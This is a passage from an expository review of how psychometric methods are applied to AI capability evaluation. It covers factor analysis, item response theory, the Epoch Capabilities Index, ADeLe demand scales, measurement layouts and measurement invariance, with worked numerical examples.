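Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, but these results are less contradictory than they seem. The three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie them. The test suites also differed, since only Burnell and colleagues' included pure next-word prediction tasks.

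A general factor might mostly reflect the size of the models, since larger models do better at most tasks. Size here means the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) a developer chooses to give a model, which has no counterpart in people. Kearns argues that both factor analysis and principal components tend to produce a stand-in for size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores. When fitted to a collection of difficult tasks, this statistical model had no dominant factor that tracked size, and it predicted scores on other tasks better than a method based on components did. A factor can still be a capability if it tracks size, since larger models may be better at reasoning. But the objection does undermine the practice of concluding from such a factor's loadings that it *is* reasoning.

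Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more interested in prediction than in naming capabilities. In the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks, the largest principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three for about 97%. Each model can then be described by three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃. To predict performance on a new task, they fit

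log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

where *p* is the score on the new task. The left-hand side turns a score between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, so that a straight line is a reasonable fit. They estimated α and the βs from weaker models and used the result to predict how stronger ones would do. In this way, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from models no better than GPT-3.5. They also found that several supposedly sudden gains in ability followed a smooth curve that small models were enough to predict. None of this requires the three components to be real capabilities, because a good summary of the scores is all that the predictions need.

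### Item response theory

*Item response theory* is a family of models that give the chance of success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In a common version,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals *b*, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model with θ = 1 attempts two items that both have *a* = 1.5. Its chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, on the easier item (*b* = 0) and 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or about 0.18, on the harder one (*b* = 2).

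Researchers see only the answers and have to estimate θ from them. Suppose the model solves the easier item and fails the harder one. If θ were 1, the probability of this result would be 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67, assuming that the two answers are independent once ability is fixed. If θ were 0 or 2, it would be 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.48. The result is most likely when θ = 1, so that is the estimate. In practice, researchers don't know the difficulties either, so they estimate difficulties and abilities together from the answers of many models.

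If the model had solved both items, θ would have no best estimate, because a higher value would always make the result more likely. The difficulty of an item that every model fails has no best estimate for the same reason.

The zero and the unit of the scale are both conventions. Adding 10 to every θ and every *b* leaves θ − b unchanged, and doubling every θ and *b* while halving every *a* leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, so neither change affects any prediction. An ability of 3 therefore means nothing until someone fixes two points on the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius.

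METR's curve from the previous section has the same formula, with θ as the logarithm of a model's time horizon and *b* as the logarithm of a task's length. However, METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, rather than on the models' results. A constant yearly gain in θ means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, so the same progress can look steady in θ and explosive in hours.

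### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since benchmarks saturate quickly, developers stop using old ones, and few models take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use item response theory to place such models on a single scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

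score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before.

Two models that share no benchmark can be compared through other models that took both of their benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a new one, and a third model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 4 units harder than the old one, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old model. With real data, the slopes are also unknown, so connecting two benchmarks requires several models that took both.

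Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A benchmark's slope matters as well as its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more. ARC-AGI is therefore better for distinguishing models near its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range.

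In 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. This version does not allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Near the ends of the curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% corresponds to only 22 points above it. The capability estimates are therefore sensitive to the value that replaces 100%, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

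The index predicts some results that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon for about 60% of the models with known horizons, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The same method gave 0.75 using only GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 0.62. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. But newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so any good measure of general progress should predict time horizons fairly well when the models span several years.

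### What one number leaves out

A single scale cannot show that each of two models is better than the other at something. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable scores higher, with 167 to Astra's 164. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark.

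"General capability" here means capability at the kinds of task that benchmark makers have chosen to test, and the choice of benchmarks determines how much each skill counts. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Cybersecurity has almost no weight in the general index because the index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber version, for which Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks.

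A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single number with four. It was partly motivated by comparisons with people, most of whom find abstract puzzles easy and difficult science questions almost impossible, whereas many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can produce both orders. In the extended version, the expected score is roughly

g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

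where *g* is the score from guessing, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and each *a* is the weight of one ability. The researchers named the four abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering benchmarks).

Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and when the researchers fitted this formula without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. They had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and that a new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the abilities, although four still placed the human groups and some older models differently. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores better than a single number did.

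Some of its results depend heavily on the assumptions. No leading model had scores on the eight benchmarks that best define legacy QA, so the positions of today's models on that axis come from the assumptions. The sum in the formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. That would be wrong for the hidden maze in the toy theory, where a system without memory fails however well it plans. A version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once did not produce a stable fit.

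### Capabilities that produce no factor

Factor analysis and item response theory explain differences between models' scores, so neither can detect a capability that every model has or that none has. The table shows invented scores for four recent text-only models, A to D, and one old model.

| Test | A | B | C | D | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
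| Arithmetic | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| French | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| Questions about a video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher tests only models A to D. Their arithmetic and French scores have a correlation of zero, so there is no general factor. Their scores for following instructions and understanding video don't vary, so neither can correlate with anything, even though a model that ignored the instructions would fail every other test.

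Now the researcher adds the old model. The correlation between arithmetic and French rises from 0 to 0.88, and each correlates with following instructions at 0.94. A single factor fits these three correlations perfectly, with a loading of 1.00 for following instructions and 0.94 for each of the others. This factor looks like a general ability, but it appeared without any change in A to D. If the researcher instead added a model that could watch videos, the scores in that row would vary too.

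The same effect can influence correlations between real benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that these figures depend on which models were tested. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that differ so much in capability will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Correlations may be much lower between benchmarks that have been run only on recent models.

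The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method described in the next section, makes this a central objection to factor analysis. *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities changes little over time, while the population of AI models changes every few months. It also calls it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three capabilities when their strengths are so uneven. This second argument is weaker, because the number of factors is the number of main ways in which the tested models differ. Four models that each had a hundred abilities could still differ in only one of them. But the argument is a good reason not to read "one factor" as "one capability". Later studies have tested whether factors persist when the models or the tests change.

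The ADeLe Team also applies the objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and says that Anthropic discusses the same limitation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests. The card supports this only in part. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its score less certain. Few results connected the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

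Anthropic also tested the effect of removing groups of models. To check whether progress had sped up, it calculated the ratio of the recent yearly gain in capability to the earlier one. This ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic removed these groups or families of benchmarks, but it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date chosen as the start of the recent period. A stable ratio gives only limited reassurance about the scores themselves, because shifting or stretching the whole scale would change every model's score without changing the ratio.

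## Estimating one model's capabilities from the demands of tasks

Factor analysis and item response theory need results from many models, and one model's estimate can change when the comparison includes different models. The alternative is to specify in advance each item's *demand*, which is how much of a given capability it requires, and then find the capability levels that best explain one model's successes and failures. If an agent usually reaches rewards less than 20 metres away and usually misses those farther away, its navigation level is 20 metres, however well other agents do.

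### From task features to a chance of success

Section one described how Burden and colleagues use an agent's results on several tasks to explain its failure on another. They do this with a *measurement layout*, a network of equations that predicts the result of a task from the task's features and the agent's properties. The agent's properties are its capability levels, its biases (such as a preference for turning left) and a noise level for anything the layout doesn't explain. Burden and colleagues write the equations, which they call *linking functions*, using what they know about the task.

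Their simpler layout is for tasks in which an agent has to reach a visible reward in a simulated arena. It has two capabilities, navigation and vision:

navigation success = σ(navigation level − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

vision success = σ(vision level − visual demand)

σ is the same S-shaped curve as in earlier sections. "Behind" is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind, so a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away. "Side" is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for straight ahead. The visual demand is higher for smaller rewards.

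Suppose an agent has a navigation level of 4 and a vision level of 1.0. The reward is straight ahead at a distance of 2, and its visual demand is 1.5. Leaving out bias and noise, the agent's chances are

navigation: σ(4 − 2) = 0.88

vision: σ(1.0 − 1.5) = 0.38

both: 0.88 × 0.38 = 0.33

Burden and colleagues multiply the two probabilities because an agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from being able to walk to it. Psychometricians call such capabilities *non-compensatory*. Even perfect navigation would not raise this agent's chance of success above 0.38. If we added the two margins, as the four-ability version of the Epoch index does, good navigation would make up for poor vision and the chance of success would be σ(2 − 0.5) = 0.82.

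Burden and colleagues estimate an agent's levels from its results. They start by treating every level within a range as equally likely, then use Bayesian inference to find which combinations of levels make those results most probable. If the agent reaches large rewards at any distance but misses small ones nearby, the most likely explanation is a low vision level. The agent's noise level acts as a weight, so a higher noise level moves its predicted chance of success closer to a constant that doesn't depend on the task.

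### Real competitors and simulated agents

Burden and colleagues first applied this layout to the results of 68 agents from a competition on 69 tasks, without any knowledge of how the agents worked. Two agents had nearly the same success rate but different estimated profiles, shown here with standard deviations.

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
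| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 |

AirbrainNM seems to be better at seeing and daydayup at navigating, a difference that does not show in their success rates. But the estimates from the 69 tasks are too uncertain to confirm this difference.

Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks to test the profiles. The profiles predicted results on those tasks better than an agent's average success rate did, but only for agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks. The published formula may partly explain why the predictions were weak for the best agents. Vision levels stop at 1.9, so the predicted chance of success cannot exceed σ(1.9), or 0.87, yet the competition's winner succeeded on 99% of the tasks.

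Nobody knew the competitors' real capabilities, so this study could not show whether the profiles were right. For a second study, one group of researchers invented 30 simulated agents and generated their results on 2,188 items from an object-permanence test. Another group estimated the agents' profiles without knowing their design. This group's layout had seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, moving over flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava.

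The second group described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but also had a single weakness, such as falling into lava. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimate of object permanence was 0.28 for all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 whose designs used only what the layout included.

The mistakes arose because the layout lacked a relevant feature. One agent tended to fail when a bright green object hid the reward. The layout ignored colour, and the group concluded that the agent had a slight weakness with lava. Another agent, described in section one, had solid object permanence in the cup tasks but very little elsewhere. The layout did not distinguish types of task, and the cup tasks happened to be the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. The estimates therefore suggested that the agent lacked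 object permanence and had trouble with platforms.

More worryingly, the group credited object permanence to two agents that merely went to where the reward was last visible. This rule worked almost everywhere but failed in tasks adapted from an experiment with chicks, in which the lights go out while the reward rolls out of sight, and an agent following the rule falls into lava. Only 36 of the 2,188 items tested object permanence this way, too few to affect the estimate much. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such items more weight, but researchers would again have to think of the rule first.

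### Eighteen demand scales

Writing a measurement layout requires detailed knowledge of the task, and language models are given too many kinds of task for researchers to write a layout for each. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate every item on the same 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method is called ADeLe, from "annotated demand levels". Each scale runs from 0, meaning the item does not require the capability, to 5 or more.

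- **Eleven scales cover cognitive capabilities**, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension, and "mind modelling", or working out what other people believe and want.
- **Five cover knowledge**, for example of the natural sciences or of everyday life.
- **Two cover other sources of difficulty.** *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared before, for instance in a textbook. *Volume* depends on how long a competent person would need. Ten easy additions in one question have more volume than one, but require no better grasp of arithmetic.

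Zhou and colleagues also record how hard it is to guess the answer. A question with four options gets 75%, the chance that a random guess is wrong.

In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues say this item might have a demand of 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

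Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to the version published in *Nature* under the same title, explain that the levels refer to people. An item is at level *l* if a random group of 10^l people would have about a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. If *q* is the share of people who would get it right, then

1 − (1 − q)^(10^l) = 0.95

This gives a *q* of 26% at level 1, 0.3% at level 3 and 0.003% at level 5. In practice, an item's level comes from a rubric rather than from testing 100,000 people. Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels in words, with three examples of each level. The language model GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

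To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of items and then agreed on a joint level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83, and its ratings were nearly as useful for predicting models' results, so the method does not depend on one rater. GPT-4o also took the test, so it might misjudge the same items that it gets wrong. There was little sign of this, as the correlation between its disagreements with the human raters and its failures averaged −0.06 across the scales.

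### Reading a level from a success curve

Most items have several demands, so a model may fail a reasoning item because it lacks the knowledge. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out some of the items. To estimate a model's logical reasoning, they

1. take the items at each level of logical reasoning, and keep only those on which no other demand is higher;
2. calculate the model's success rate at each level;
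3. fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises, and take the level at which it passes 50%.

A capability level of 4 therefore means the model solves only about half of such items at level 4. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, this procedure kept about 3,800 items. The model solved 62% of them, and its level was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its average below 40% but leave its level at 4.3.

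The strongest models still solve well over half of the level-5 items on some scales, so their curves fall to 50% only beyond the range of the test. Their estimated levels therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues fix the far end of the curve by assuming that every model would fail at a hypothetical level 20, and they give this point as much weight in the fit as all the real results together. This assumption makes little difference when success already falls steeply within the tested range, but estimated levels of 6 or 7 are partly guesses.

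Zhou and colleagues estimated profiles for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, of which OpenAI's o1 was the strongest. Larger models had higher levels of knowledge. Models trained to reason at length did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, as expected, and also at identifying relevant information and at mind modelling. The mind modelling result is less certain because only about 300 items were available for it.

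### Predicting success on new items

If the demand levels describe something real about the items, they should help predict which new items a model will solve. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor that used only an item's 18 demand levels and its guessability. They compared it with two predictors based on the wording of the question, one a fine-tuned language model and the other a program that used *word embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). They also tried other sets of ratings.

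The table gives the average AUROC for telling solved items from failed ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| What the predictor used | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The five most useful demands and guessability | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
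| Question text, with word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Volume, atypicality and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The predictor trained on demand levels was no more accurate than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but it kept more of its accuracy on new benchmarks. Once the items had ratings, training it took four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

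For the last row, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this single rating gave about four fifths of the improvement over guessing that all 18 scales and guessability gave together. Much of the scales' predictive power may therefore come from how hard a question is rather than which capabilities it requires.

These predictors also make no use of the models' capability profiles. They learn directly from each model's successes and failures at different combinations of demands. Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles separately with a formula that compares each capability level *aᵢ* with the matching demand *dᵢ*:

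chance of success = [average of σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r]^(1/r)

The average also includes a term for guessing. When *r* is 1, this is an ordinary average, and strengths can make up for weaknesses. As *r* approaches 0, a single serious weakness counts for more. Of the values tried, an *r* of 0.25 worked best, with an AUROC of 0.76. But the formula was poorly calibrated: its predicted probabilities were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.01 for the trained predictors on familiar tasks. The evidence that the profiles predict success is therefore weaker than the evidence that the demand levels do.

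### What benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark's items require the capability that its makers say it measures. Zhou and colleagues check whether a benchmark is *sensitive*, with items at a range of levels of the intended capability, and *specific*, with few other demands. They found that many benchmarks lacked at least one of these properties. The reasoning part of a Chinese civil service exam, which is meant to test logic, also made considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of levels to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

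The ADeLe Team later gave 14 benchmarks a validity score. The score is the number of capabilities that a benchmark was both supposed to measure and did measure, divided by the number that it was supposed to measure, did measure, or both. The highest score was 40%, for SciBench, a set of science problems. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the SAT and LSAT, two American admissions tests.

The audit's standard is strict, so a zero is less damning than it sounds. A benchmark of only hard logic problems fails the sensitivity test, but success on it would still be good evidence that a model can reason. Extra demands are also harmless if every model meets them easily. For example, every word problem requires reading, but this matters only if some of the models read badly. The audit is more useful for finding particular problems, such as a science benchmark that models fail mainly because they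 can't do the arithmetic, than for ranking benchmarks by validity.

### How far the estimates depend on other models

Zhou and colleagues call their capability levels "non-populational", meaning that they do not depend on which other models took the test. This is true in one important respect, since adding a new model to the comparison does not change the other models' levels, whereas in item response theory it can change both the abilities and the difficulties.

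The estimated levels can still change with the choice of items, even if every item is rated correctly. Suppose a model has a level of 5 in logical reasoning and 3 in formal knowledge (mathematics, logic and computer science), and needs both to succeed, as in a measurement layout. In one test suite, every item with a reasoning demand of 4 also has a knowledge demand of 4. The model's chance of success on these items is σ(5 − 4) × σ(3 − 4) = 0.20, so its estimated reasoning level will be below 4. In another suite, the same reasoning items have a knowledge demand of only 1. The chance is then σ(5 − 4) × σ(3 − 1) = 0.64, so the estimate will be above 4. Both sets of items pass Zhou and colleagues' filter, because no other demand is higher than the one for reasoning.

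Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their filter makes the results depend on how demands correlate in the items they used. Some of these correlations are high; the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. Zhou and colleagues reply that one can still write items that are high on one scale and low on the other. Such items would show that the two demands are distinct, but a test can help separate a model's two capabilities only if it contains enough of them. Burden and colleagues' test was better in this respect because it paired hidden rewards with visible ones.

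The scales also depend on a population of people, because the levels refer to how many people could solve an item. That population is more stable than that of AI models, which makes it a better reference point, but it may not be a good guide to which items are hard for models.

### Who chooses the capabilities

With measurement layouts and ADeLe, researchers choose the capabilities before seeing any results, whereas in factor analysis they name the factors after deriving them from the scores. Zhou and colleagues adapted most of the capabilities in ADeLe from an earlier list based on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research, keeping those that apply to text. Their 18 scales do not include planning.

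Other researchers have chosen different sets of capabilities. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) drew on textbooks of human cognition to define 14 domains, including planning and decision-making, and 91 narrower skills. Google DeepMind published its own cognitive framework in March 2026, with different categories again. The ADeLe Team describe it as better grounded than some rival proposals but object that it has no general scales for rating items. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) also use 18 capabilities, but their set differs from that of Zhou and colleagues. It includes working memory, which Zhou and colleagues had dismissed as not very informative about AI, although some of the same researchers worked on both projects.

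The ADeLe Team say the initial choice of scales matters little, because researchers can test which scales predict results and keep the useful ones. Zhou and colleagues' own comparisons suggest it can matter a good deal. The AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.58 when they rated items with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, and 0.56 when they used a list of six common uses of AI, such as summarising and finding information. Neither list was designed to describe the demands of test items, so a fairer comparison would be with another detailed list of cognitive capabilities, such as Fang and colleagues'.

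Demand levels based on what people find difficult may also suit models badly. Fang and colleagues use the term "ability inversion" for models that do well on advanced tasks but make mistakes in elementary ones, such as counting. ADeLe would give a counting item a low demand level because most people find it easy, so if a model with a high level of quantitative reasoning failed the item, the demand level would not explain why.

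We can check for this by seeing whether models do worse as the rated demand rises. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues looked at the items where that scale's demand was the highest or tied for highest. On 17 of the 18 scales, models succeeded less often at higher levels. The exception was spatial and physical reasoning, where demand was only weakly related to success. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, which contain few such items. Another possible explanation is that people and models find different spatial problems hard.

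Even a scale that predicts success may not measure the capability it is named after. In Zhou and colleagues' predictors, the most useful scale on average was the one for recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. But Zhou and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, and a model can answer a question correctly without recognising what it doesn't know. Perhaps GPT-4o gave high ratings on this scale to obscure or misleading questions, which models get wrong for other reasons. The same doubt arises with Burden and colleagues' simulated agents, whose capabilities we know. A profile that wrongly attributed object permanence to the two agents following the "last visible" rule would still have predicted most of their results.

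### Matching models to jobs

Companies deciding where to use AI need to know whether a model suits tasks that are not in any benchmark. In a study that appeared in August 2026, Prunty and colleagues estimated capability profiles for six AI systems by a method based on ADeLe. They also asked 410 employees in six fields of work how important each of the 18 capabilities was for their tasks. Employees know their own work, even though they may know little about AI, and their answers should stay useful for longer than a judgement about what current models can do.

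The systems' strengths and weaknesses varied more across capabilities than across model families. The requirements of different jobs also overlapped heavily. Both findings suggest that a profile will help more in choosing tasks for AI than in choosing between AI systems.

Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate the demands of workplace tasks on the same scales as the benchmark items, but few collections of such tasks exist. Their suitability scores therefore weight each capability by its importance, without accounting for whether the system has enough of it. Suppose a task depends 90% on language and 10% on spatial reasoning, and a system has a level of 5 in language and 1 in spatial reasoning. A weighted average gives it 4.6 out of 5. But if the task requires a spatial level of 3, the formula from the measurement layouts would put its chance of success at no more than σ(1 − 3),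 or 0.12. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores only to decide which tasks are worth a trial.

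## Whether capabilities keep their identity from one test suite to another

A company that chooses a model for its high level of reasoning assumes that reasoning at work is the same capability as reasoning in a benchmark. Researchers make a similar assumption whenever they carry a result from one test suite, or one set of models, to another. A shared name is weak evidence for it, since tests of "situational awareness" can have very few tasks in common. Four kinds of stability would be better evidence:

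- **Stable rankings:** models come in the same order on both suites.
- **Stable factors:** factor analysis of each suite gives the same factors, with similar tests loading on each.
- **Measurement invariance:** a given level of the capability leads to the same expected score in every group of test-takers.
- **Successful prediction:** results on one suite predict results on tests outside it.

Models can keep their ranking on a new test even when their scores change. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how Recht and colleagues remade the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models kept their order on the new images, although the accuracy of individual models changed a good deal. But other researchers have found pairs of test sets on which models' accuracies were unrelated, or on which the models that did better on one did worse on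 the other.

Changing only the answer format can change how models rank. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. Models answered the same 200 problems twice, once by choosing from eight options and once by writing the answer.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer |
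|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 came last of the three models in one format and first in the other. It was also the only one that reasoned before answering, because the researchers had switched off reasoning for the other two. Reasoning may have helped it more on questions without answer options.

### Measurement invariance

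Measurement invariance is the strictest of the four, and it is easiest to explain with the simplest equation for a test score:

expected score = intercept + loading × capability

The intercept is the expected score at a capability of zero. Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.5 for all models, but an intercept of 0.2 for one group and 0.4 for another, perhaps because developers trained the second group on the answer format. If a model in the first group scores 0.6, its capability is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.8. A model in the second group with the same score has a capability of (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.4.

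Sühr and colleagues use a general definition from William Meredith, which does not depend on this equation:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the level of the capability, *g* is the group, and F gives the probability of each range of scores. In words, once we know a model's level of the capability, also knowing its group does not help us predict its score.

Psychometricians also distinguish weaker grades of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

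- **Configural:** the same tests depend on the same factors in every group.
- **Metric:** the loadings are equal as well.
- **Scalar, or strong:** the intercepts are equal as well.
- **Strict:** the errors are equally large as well, so the tests are equally precise for everyone.

The benchmark in the example has metric invariance but not scalar invariance. An extra 0.1 in the score means an extra 0.2 in capability in both groups, so we can compare how much the groups improved over a year, but we cannot use their scores to say which group is ahead.

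To test for invariance, researchers usually specify which tests depend on which factors, estimate the loadings and intercepts separately in each group, and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. This procedure can detect a benchmark that favours one group more than the other benchmarks do, but not a suite that favours the group throughout. If every benchmark in a suite had an intercept 0.2 higher for the second group, the scores would be the same as if that group's capability were 0.4 higher. If a developer trained its models on the format that all the benchmarks share, the higher scores could therefore look like a real gain in capability.

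Sühr and colleagues doubt that we can assume invariance even between language models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a model fine-tuned on legal questions could score higher overall than one that is much better at chemistry. They argue that it would be absurd to say that training on law had raised the model's general intelligence. The model would have become better at answering legal questions, but that is not what people usually mean when they treat the MMLU average as a measure of general ability.

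### People and language models on the same test

*Position* mainly criticises the use of human tests on AI. As an example, Sühr and colleagues examined a personality questionnaire item that asks how far people agree that they are inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). They then gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times and analysed each run as if it were a person. The loading was 0.25, which corresponds to 6% of the variation, and the item depended about as much on neuroticism (0.24) and conscientiousness (−0.21). They conclude that the item cannot measure a language model's personality.

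The comparison covers one item, concerns a personality trait rather than a capability, and does not test whether the two loadings differ by more than chance. A deeper problem is that a hundred runs of one model are not like a hundred people. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of open-mindedness, its answers would vary between runs only by chance, and the loading would be close to zero even if the item measured that level perfectly. The data partly fit this reading, since GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable. The alternative is to test many different models, but that requires deciding what a representative sample of models would be.

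Their objection to comparing averages is stronger. Some studies call a model's personality human-like because its average scores are close to people's. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human averages in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. These questionnaires word some items in reverse, so a model that always chose "agree a little" would score 4 on half the items and 2 on the other half. Its average of 3 would fall within the human range even though its answers didn't depend on the questions.

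The evidence about capabilities is better, although it comes from small samples and not from a formal test of invariance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, people did much worse on the text version of Raven's matrices than on the picture version. Nine people per format got about 44% of the text problems right, while an earlier study put human accuracy on the pictures at 81%. Models did better on the text version. The two versions use different problems, so part of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty, but that would not explain why people do better on one version and models on the other. A person and a model with equal scores on the pictures would probably have unequal scores on the text. At least one version must therefore relate to abstract reasoning differently in people and models.

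The same paper reports a similar contrast in a memory task, in which the test-taker searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture. The test mostly measures how well people remember where they have looked, whereas models' scores seem to depend more on how well they read the picture.

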